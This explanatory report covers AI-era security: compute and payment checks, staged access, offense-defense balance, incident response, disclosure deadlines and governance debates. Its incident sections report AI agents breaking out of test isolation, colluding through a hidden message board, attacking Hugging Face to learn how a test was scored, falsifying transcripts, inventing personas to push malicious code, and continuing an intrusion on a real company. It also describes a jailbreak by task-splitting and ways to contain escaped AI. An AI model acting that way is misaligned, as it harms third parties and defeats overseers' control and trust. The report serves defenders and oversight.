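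In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed making cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. A customer could try to stay below a reporting threshold by splitting the work among several providers. Splitting the work makes training slower and more difficult, but because customers could still try it, providers have another reason to pool their records.

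These checks are much less useful against someone who only wants to use a model. Training a model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but adapting an existing one is relatively cheap, and Rescorla notes that the smallest models run on ordinary laptops. A criminal with a downloaded model may need so little computing power that a provider couldn't tell the job from thousands of legitimate ones.

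Training is also getting cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. A threshold that now affects a handful of companies would then either miss that model or have to cover many small organisations.

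A cloud provider's identity check could obstruct a misaligned AI that had copied its own weights, because the AI would need somewhere to run. It would have to break into someone's computers, use a false identity or find a person willing to rent machines for it. The check is easier to justify for a customer who wants a thousand chips than for one who wants to host a small website.

Chip tracking is meant to detect smuggling. A trusted server sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km away, because nothing travels faster than light. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not nearer. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location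 before export.

A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, though. Someone in a country where the chip can't legally be sold may be able to rent it over the internet, so tracking chips won't replace checks on customers. Tracking also covers only the chips that have the feature. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Huawei made up for weaker chips by connecting hundreds of them, including foreign ones it had obtained through sanctions loopholes.

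### Payments and identity

Banks have much more experience with this kind of check. Their software learns how a customer usually spends and can flag an unusual payment within milliseconds. According to the trade association UK Finance, British banks stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024 and £722 million got through, so they stopped about two-thirds of it by value.

Criminals took another £451 million by tricking customers into making payments themselves. These payments are harder to catch because customers make them from their own accounts. A hijacked AI agent poses the same problem. British banks now compare the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. If a thief has replaced a supplier's account number with their own, the names won't match, whether a clerk or an AI agent makes the payment.

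Banks are much worse at finding criminal money when everyone involved in the payment wants to hide it. Europol estimated that European Union authorities permanently confiscated only about 1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. This figure isn't directly comparable with the fraud figures, because confiscation requires an investigation and a court case as well as a warning from a bank. Europol found in 2017 that authorities investigated only about a tenth of the warnings they received.

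Financial checks are weakest against cheap attacks that require only ordinary purchases. The September 11, 2001 attacks cost less than $500,000, and the official US inquiry found that no bank had reported the hijackers' transactions as suspicious beforehand. A payment for laboratory equipment or a rented server would look just as ordinary.

A bank's records can link purchases that look harmless individually, and other businesses can rely on its identity checks. If a DNA supplier accepts only payments from a verified account in the customer's name, it is harder for a customer to return under a new name. People can get around this with cryptocurrency, a stolen account or a willing accomplice, so a supplier with a suspicious order needs to do more than check that the payment went through.

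### Giving defenders a head start

In software, defenders can remove the weakness itself. If a model can find flaws that would let an attacker into a computer, its developer can give it to defenders first, so that they can fix the flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Bernardi and colleagues recommended this approach, called staged access, in 2024 as a way to give society time to adapt.

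Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, but OpenAI said in September that it planned to offer less restrictive safeguards through Daybreak. Vetting defenders in advance could also help in an emergency like Hugging Face's, when commercial models refused to analyse the attack.

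Mozilla reported that Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox web browser. The company fixed them in a single release, but few software makers could respond that quickly. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it said that over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. Mythos had found them only recently, but the backlog shows that vulnerabilities can be found much faster than they can be fixed.

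AI can help with repairs too. In a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, concluded in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and fixed 43. But someone still has to check that a fix doesn't break anything else, and many widely used programs depend on a few people with very little funding. Rescorla thinks governments could do a lot of good by funding this work, giving priority to hospitals, power, water and transport, and to open-source software that much of the internet uses.

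Estimates of how long the head start lasts range from about three months to a year. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. In July 2026, Rescorla, citing Epoch's data, put the historical lag of the best Chinese models, which are also the best open-weight models, at six months to a year. He added that two recent Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, were competitive on some tasks.

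The difference between these estimates matters a lot. Suppose a software maker publishes a fix a month after defenders get the model, and each month half of the remaining users install it. Four months after defenders get the model, one user in eight is still exposed, but after eight months fewer than one in a hundred are.

That calculation may be too optimistic. Attackers can study a published fix to work out what it repaired, so they don't always have to wait for a better model. According to Rescorla, people have already used open-weight models to find and exploit vulnerabilities, so defenders no longer have a head start on flaws those models can find. An organisation with access to the model could also let an attacker use it. If each of 50 organisations has a 1% chance of doing so, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will. Giving more defenders access gets more software fixed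 but raises that risk.

### Do attackers or defenders gain?

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked more generally who benefits if attackers and defenders both become more capable. They argued that in some fields, including cybersecurity, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with the same probability p. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can break in if it finds at least one that the defender missed, which has the probability

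1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Chance that the attacker can break in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

When attacker and defender are both weak, the attacker rarely finds a flaw in the software. As both improve, the attacker is more likely to find a flaw the defender missed. Once both are very good, there are few flaws left to find. Better AI could therefore make software much less secure for a while, even if it eventually makes software safer.

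Rescorla, a former chief technology officer of Firefox, thinks attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time. They have tools similar to those of defenders and are likely to find the same flaws, often before defenders can deploy a fix. Software maintainers already receive duplicate reports from researchers whose AI tools have found the same problem. There is also much software that nobody has examined with such tools.

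Mozilla replies that a program contains a finite number of flaws, so defenders can eventually find them all. Rescorla accepts that this may be true in the long run, but points out that Mozilla had early access to Mythos, which most defenders do not have.

Early access helps partly because the two sides' tools are similar. Correlated errors, a problem when two AI models approve the same payment, can help the defender here. If both sides use the same model and it always finds the same flaws, a defender who searches first and fixes everything leaves the attacker with nothing to find. The table assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, so it understates the value of going first. Companies can routinely search new code before they release it, when no outsider has seen it. An attacker who searches in a different way, or for longer, may still find something.

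Also, a program has a finite number of flaws only if it stops changing. AI now writes a lot of new code, and Rescorla warns that engineers can't review it all carefully. AI could also rewrite old programs in languages that rule out some common kinds of flaw. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, moved to such a language, Rust, in less than two weeks with the help of an Anthropic model. It isn't yet clear whether such large rewrites make software more secure, though formal verification could help to answer this for the most important parts.

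None of this carries over easily to biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and distribute. Even if AI helped attackers and defenders equally with biology, an attacker might still have months before the defence was ready. That makes it more important to control the physical steps an attack requires, such as DNA synthesis, even if the checks miss some attempts.

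Some machines are hard to fix. A hospital scanner or a waterworks pump may run software whose maker has gone out of business, or may be too important to switch off for an update. Finding another flaw in it doesn't help if nobody can install the repair, so its owner has to keep it off the internet and have a way to manage without it.

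## How are failures caught, contained and reported?

Some attempts will get past every safeguard described so far. The harm then depends on how soon someone notices, whether they can stop it, and whether they warn the people affected. Most of the evidence comes from five incidents in 2025 and 2026. AI systems did most of the work in all five, but someone intended the harm in only one, the espionage campaign.

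| Incident | Who or what acted | What failed | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign, 2025 | Hackers using Claude | The model's refusals | Anthropic | About two months from detection to publication |
| Anthropic's security tests, from April 2026 | Three Claude models | A block on internet access that nobody had put in place | Anthropic, reviewing old records | Three to four months before Anthropic contacted victims, for the earliest case |
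| Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | An OpenAI research agent | The portal's security and the limits on the agent | OpenAI, reviewing old records | 83 days before OpenAI told the agency |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 700 OpenAI agents | Isolation from the internet | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days before OpenAI told Hugging Face, 10 before it told the public |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests, July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and, in one run, GPT-5.6 Sol | Internet access wider than the task | A software maintainer and the institute's own monitoring | About a week from detection to publication |

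### Agents that broke through a boundary

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software. The agents had no direct internet access and had to download software through an internal service, but they exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

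OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 shows that the company had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to the test, but those on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the download service, and the next day staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the service, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

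The monitoring worked two weeks before the break-in, but the response failed. Even a small chance of preventing a break-in can justify pausing a test. If a pause costs $50,000 and a break-in costs $10 million, for example, pausing is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing the break-in. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is a false alarm. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alert.

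OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight. Outsiders haven't checked why staff let the test continue in June, because the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine.

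The test itself contributed to the problem. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. When agents couldn't solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. Developers could check that tasks are solvable and let agents report any they think are impossible, much as Wiser Human gave agents a way to escalate a grievance.

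The main remedy for a broken boundary is to add a second one that doesn't share its weaknesses. In early July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and left the service running. After 20 July, it removed the service from this environment. It now runs high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network restrictions, so an agent that finds a flaw in one still has to get through the other.

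### Agents with more access than they needed

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access so they could download tools. The agents never broke a boundary, so a stronger one would not have helped. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs.

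In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Someone else who suspected the code opened it only in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm but said that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

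AISI's monitoring also worked, although nobody had designed it for this. It flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. But the agents had been taking such actions for up to three days, and monitoring built to follow the exercise could have blocked those actions sooner.

The remedy here is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that needs to download tools can be allowed to reach a few download sites but not to open accounts or send messages. AISI is building finer controls of this kind and will no longer grant internet access by default. It also found that some instructions had wrongly led agents to think they couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs without that error.

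Anthropic's case falls between these two. It had meant to cut its agents off from the internet, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what followed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of the company's data.
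- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The public library that hosted the package removed it automatically after about an hour.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system, then stopped when it realised that the company was real.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. That explains much of their behaviour, but Opus 4.7 carried on even after recognising that its target was real. Three unmatched cases aren't enough to show that newer models behave better.

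Anthropic needed a check that the barrier existed more than it needed a better barrier. Before each test, a program could try to reach an outside website from inside the environment and cancel the test if the connection succeeded.

In the Medicare case, the agent did need the web, because its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the national health insurance scheme. It obtained some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. A list of approved websites might not have prevented this, because the list might have included the portal, which publishes the kind of statistics the agent was looking for. OpenAI would also have had to limit what the agent could send to a website.

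Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calling the breach of the portal "not super-sophisticated". A human hacker could presumably have used the same flaw, so the portal needed repair regardless of who attacked it.

### An attack that people directed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of its coding agent. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the activity to a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions.

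The hackers got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for a security company and splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Monitoring the accounts worked better because it showed how the tasks fitted together. Over ten days, Anthropic closed the accounts it identified, warned victims and contacted the authorities.

People can also gain access to a model without authorisation. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a claim that an unauthorised group had reached Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier. The model had been available to selected organisations for only a few days. If the claim is right, staged access failed at a supplier, where Anthropic had less control.

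### What a response involves

Responders may have very little time to notice an intrusion. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours over a weekend to get from a single machine at Hugging Face to administrator control over several groups of machines. Hugging Face detected them with an AI system that sorts through security warnings. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

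The next step is to revoke stolen credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, so that the intruder can't log in again. This has to include any key that the system uses to issue new credentials. On 19 July, OpenAI agents found a copy of such a key that earlier agents had left in storage, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Other attackers also look for credentials. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity had blocked an autonomous agent looking for credentials to its cloud account, but that related attacks had obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

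Responders also isolate affected machines by cutting their network connections. At Hugging Face, the agents' last action came on 13 July, after the security team had cut off access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Isolation can interrupt legitimate work, but an intruder this fast can do a lot of damage while managers discuss whether to isolate the machines.

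Responders need to copy the logs before wiping anything. Hugging Face used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. Logs are only useful if the intruder couldn't alter them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings may concern different records, but either way a log that agents cannot write to, like the one in Jing's system, is safer.

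Good records also help responders warn victims. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and it contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack. A warning about "unusual activity" would have been much less useful.

Restoring service usually means rebuilding machines from clean copies, because an intruder may have left a hidden way back in. Deciding when it is safe to restart is harder. In July, agents got back onto the internet only a day after OpenAI's tests resumed. Whoever approves a restart should know why the first failure happened and have some evidence that the fix also blocks other routes.

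### Who pays for the damage?

Victims of criminal hackers seldom recover much, because the hackers are hard to find or have no money. If a developer's own agent causes the damage, the victim at least has a known company to sue. But the victim may have to prove negligence, and most of the evidence is in the developer's logs.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, removes part of this difficulty. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must show that the product was defective and caused their loss, but they don't have to show that the maker was careless, and courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. But only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. The directive also probably doesn't cover a research model that its developer never released.

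Another way to compensate victims comes from British banking. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom criminals trick into sending a payment, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. Victims don't have to wait for anyone to catch the thief, and both banks have a reason to prevent the fraud. AI developers could similarly pay into a fund for victims of their agents. Like any insurance, the fund might make developers less careful unless those with worse records paid more.

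### Switching off an AI system

A developer can normally stop a model by shutting down the programs that run it, but this can take days even on systems the developer manages, as it did at OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using that family of research models. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version.

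A misaligned AI that had copied its weights to other people's computers would be much harder to stop. If responders have a 99% chance of finding and removing each copy, independently of the others, they have about a 97% chance of removing all the copies when there are three. With 1,000 copies, the chance is about 0.004%, and any copy they miss could make more.

Michael Vermeer examined three last resorts in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, November 2025) and had serious doubts about all of them.

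The most violent way to contain a misaligned AI is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Covering a large area would take many explosions, and shielded computers might survive. The pulse would also damage the power grids that hospitals and water supplies depend on, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

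Shutting down the internet instead would need extraordinary cooperation between countries. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks with no central switch, and its engineers designed it to keep working when parts of it fail. Even after a shutdown, copies of the AI could keep running on disconnected machines, and the people looking for them would have lost their main way of communicating.

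The third option is to release another AI system that either hunts down the escaped one or spreads widely and uses up the computing power the escaped one needs. This would do less immediate damage than the other two options, but the new system would have to run on computers all over the world, often without their owners' permission, and it might also escape control.

Anyone using these options would also have to be sure that the threat was real. For several days, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the intrusion into its systems. A government that shut down the internet by mistake could itself cause a disaster. Cutting off a few machines on weak evidence is much easier to justify, but it is possible only while the AI is still on a few machines.

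### Who must be told, and how soon?

California, New York and the European Union set different deadlines for developers of the most capable models.

| Place | Deadline for reporting to the authorities |
|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
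| European Union (code of practice) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

The AI Act requires only that providers report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets specific deadlines, which run from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

California's 15-day reporting deadline applies only to certain incidents. The law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach probably wouldn't qualify. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Disputes over whether an incident meets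 these conditions could last well beyond the deadline.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the agent entered the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates, drawn from documents released on 23 November. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States, which is why some counts give 84 days). OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, and sent the email on 10September, after another 29 days. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September.

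A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of 12 August, Australia could have known two weeks earlier. But a deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because it would start only when the company discovered the incident. A developer that doesn't examine its records may never discover an incident to report, so a duty to report also needs a duty to monitor. The authorities that receive a report also have to pass it on, since a report to California's emergency office doesn't automatically reach an agency in Canberra.

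Monitoring has already helped. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests and that it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. This is only one case, and it happened while Australia's parliament was questioning the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon told the parliamentary hearing it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

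Victims can't be relied on to raise the alarm, because they may not notice a breach. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered its breach without the email, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed theirs either. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more.

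OpenAI promised a reporting framework in September, after an unreported AI breakout in the spring led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany (MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026)). It then said it would publish incidents that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. These deadlines are short, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready for disclosure.

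Slow reporting is common across the industry. Manifold, an AI security vendor, compiled 59 public incidents in which agents caused harm their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. The list omits undisclosed incidents, so the true median delay is probably longer.

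Organisations are slow to report ordinary data breaches too. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, Services Australia itself reported 117 of 165 breaches (71%) to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of them. The law gave it 30 days to assess each one, so a deadline may achieve little without enforcement. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

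Victims may also prefer not to disclose a breach. While Services Australia was investigating, its head of security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. A short delay can be sensible while a flaw remains open, but after that, other agencies with similar portals need to know about it.

### Learning from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

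The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

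AI developers could have used something similar in 2026. OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet through the download service in May, but Anthropic only began looking for comparable problems on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and had identified all three of its incidents by the next day. If OpenAI had shared a warning in May, Anthropic might have found its open connection about two months sooner. AISI might also have reconsidered its decision to allow open internet access, which it admits it didn't revisit quickly enough as models improved.

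Confidentiality matters because public reports can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and copycat attacks. Even outside investigators feel pressure over what they publish. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Some channels for reporting failures already exist. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The agreement evidently didn't prompt Anthropic to check its tests before July. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public incident monitor, but it relies on news reports, so it can't include near misses that never reached the press. Some of the monitor's text is also written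 by AI, as in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

Victims can also report failures. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research institute's site and impersonated its staff. The agents were taking part in a safety evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs. They accessed no private data, so a rule that covers only serious harm would not have required anyone to report the events.

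Anonymity is harder to protect in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but there are only about five leading AI developers, so a detailed report about a test environment could reveal which of them sent it, even without a name. Reports would be harder to trace if evaluators, cloud providers and companies that use agents also submitted them. The organisation that runs the reporting system could also send an urgent private warning to anyone at risk, then wait and publish several similar cases together.

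Confidential reports also shouldn't replace investigations of serious failures. In aviation, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes its findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a similar division for AI. METR wants companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically, and independent researchers to investigate the worst cases or at least review the company's investigation.

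## Should protection be centralised or spread among many?

Society can learn only from failures it survives. Some researchers fear that future technologies will let a small group cause a disaster from which society could not recover, and think only a much stronger central authority could prevent this. Others think such an authority would be the greater danger.

### The case for central power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for central power in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (technologies with mixed effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't invented one yet, but couldn't uninvent it if it did.

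Bostrom thinks this record is partly due to luck. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, both of which are very hard to make. If physics had allowed anyone to cause a nuclear explosion with common household materials, a few angry people could have destroyed city after city.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

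- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate on global problems.
- People and states have varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

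- Easy nukes: a weapon is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want to devastate civilisation can do it.
- Safe first strike: powerful actors, such as states, can cause devastation and have an incentive to, for example because whoever attacks first wins.
- Worse global warming: a great many actors each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up to devastation.
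- Surprising strangelets: the technology has a hidden danger, so its inventors cause devastation by accident. (The name comes from a fear that a physics experiment might create a form of matter that converts everything it touches.)

If nuclear weapons were easy to make, preventing their use would require extremely good policing. If one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If the police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would still succeed. Every country would need equally good policing, or attackers would move to wherever it was weakest. A safe first strike and worse global warming are mainly problems of global governance, because each actor needs a reason to believe that the others will hold back too. Hidden dangers require more caution in research.

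Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" to show what extremely good policing might involve. Everyone wears a device that continuously records video and audio, AI systems analyse the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He deliberately gives the device an Orwellian name, the "freedom tag".

He doesn't recommend building this now, and he doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident it is false. If it is true, that is a reason for stronger policing and governance, though other reasons might outweigh it. The hypothesis is hard to test. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence against it, because nobody would be left to discuss the question if a sufficiently destructive black ball had already appeared.

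### The case for dispersal

Peterson and colleagues were answering Bostrom's earlier book, *Superintelligence* (2014), but much of their argument applies here too. Bostrom's main worry in that book was that one AI system could suddenly become far more capable than everyone else and take over, so he thought it crucial to give that system the right goal. Peterson and colleagues reply that if people can control a new AI system well enough to choose its goal, they can also stop it from taking over. They recommend instead deploying many systems that serve different people and restrain one another.

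One advantage is that nobody has to decide what humanity ultimately wants. Philosophers have disagreed about this for thousands of years, and Peterson and colleagues doubt they will settle it before someone builds very advanced AI.

But the reply assumes that whoever builds the first such system wants to share it. A company or government that could control it might prefer to use it alone. If nobody could control it, nobody could give it the right goal or distribute it widely.

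Peterson and colleagues offer the US constitution as a model. Its designers had to create an institution much more powerful than any individual, out of people who might abuse that power. They aimed to avoid the worst government, tyranny, rather than to design the best one, and so they divided power among branches with opposing interests. Peterson and colleagues call this approach "depessimizing". It makes government slower, but they consider that a worthwhile tradeoff. In their view, the constitution kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years.

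The US Constitution's record is mixed. It left slavery in place until 1865 and didn't prevent a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. It was better at stopping powerful groups from dominating one another than at protecting people who had no power.

Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that civilisation serves people's interests only as long as they have skills or capital to offer. If very capable AI makes human skills worthless, people without capital, who might be the majority, will have nothing to bargain with. Peterson and colleagues suggest giving everyone alive on a chosen day an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources in space. Even if governments agreed to this, the shares would be worth something only if the AI systems, or the institutions governing them, respected human property.

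Peterson and colleagues also argue that civilisation has already passed a test by surviving companies and states far more capable than any person. But companies and states are made up of people, who can refuse an order. AI could remove that check by making coups possible with few accomplices. So civilisation's survival so far is weaker evidence about a world in which AI systems do most of the work.

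### Making attacks less effective

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, makes a different argument for spreading protection among many. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he proposes "d/acc" (defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration). He wants society to develop technologies that favour defence over attack faster, particularly those people can use without depending on a central authority. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true.

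Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others. If cleaner air, better masks and quick tests prevent 70% of those infections, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. These defences work whether the disease came from a terrorist, an AI system, a laboratory accident or nature. They also make the freedom tag less necessary, because a person who releases the disease no longer causes a catastrophe.

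Buterin thinks strong defences also protect freedom. People who can easily defend themselves are harder to conquer and have less need for a powerful protector. He gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

This approach can reduce but not eliminate the disagreement with Bostrom, who also wants to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Clean air doesn't protect against a nuclear explosion, and nobody can promise that a defence will exist for every future weapon. The balance between attack and defence can also shift as both improve.

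Buterin is less confident than Peterson and colleagues that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Ethereum's developers have worked hard to stop any one program or group of participants from dominating the network. He says this experience makes him worry that such a balance is inherently unstable.

### How each arrangement fails

Whether spreading protection among many organisations makes people safer depends largely on how many of them have to go wrong to cause a disaster. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of turning malicious in any year, independently of the others.

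| Who holds the dangerous power | Chance of disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| One organisation | 1% |
| Ten organisations, any of which can cause the disaster alone | 9.6% |
| Ten organisations, six of which must cooperate | About 1 in 5 billion |
| The same, but in 1% of years a shared flaw turns all ten malicious | About 1% |

Giving ten organisations a weapon that any of them can use alone makes disaster almost ten times as likely, but dividing a power so that six of them must act together to use it makes disaster almost impossible, unless they share a flaw. Bostrom is mainly worried about weapons that one group can use, while Peterson and colleagues are mainly worried about someone seizing power, which has usually required many people to cooperate. Both can be right, and a society could restrict access to the weapon while dividing the authority to enforce the restriction.

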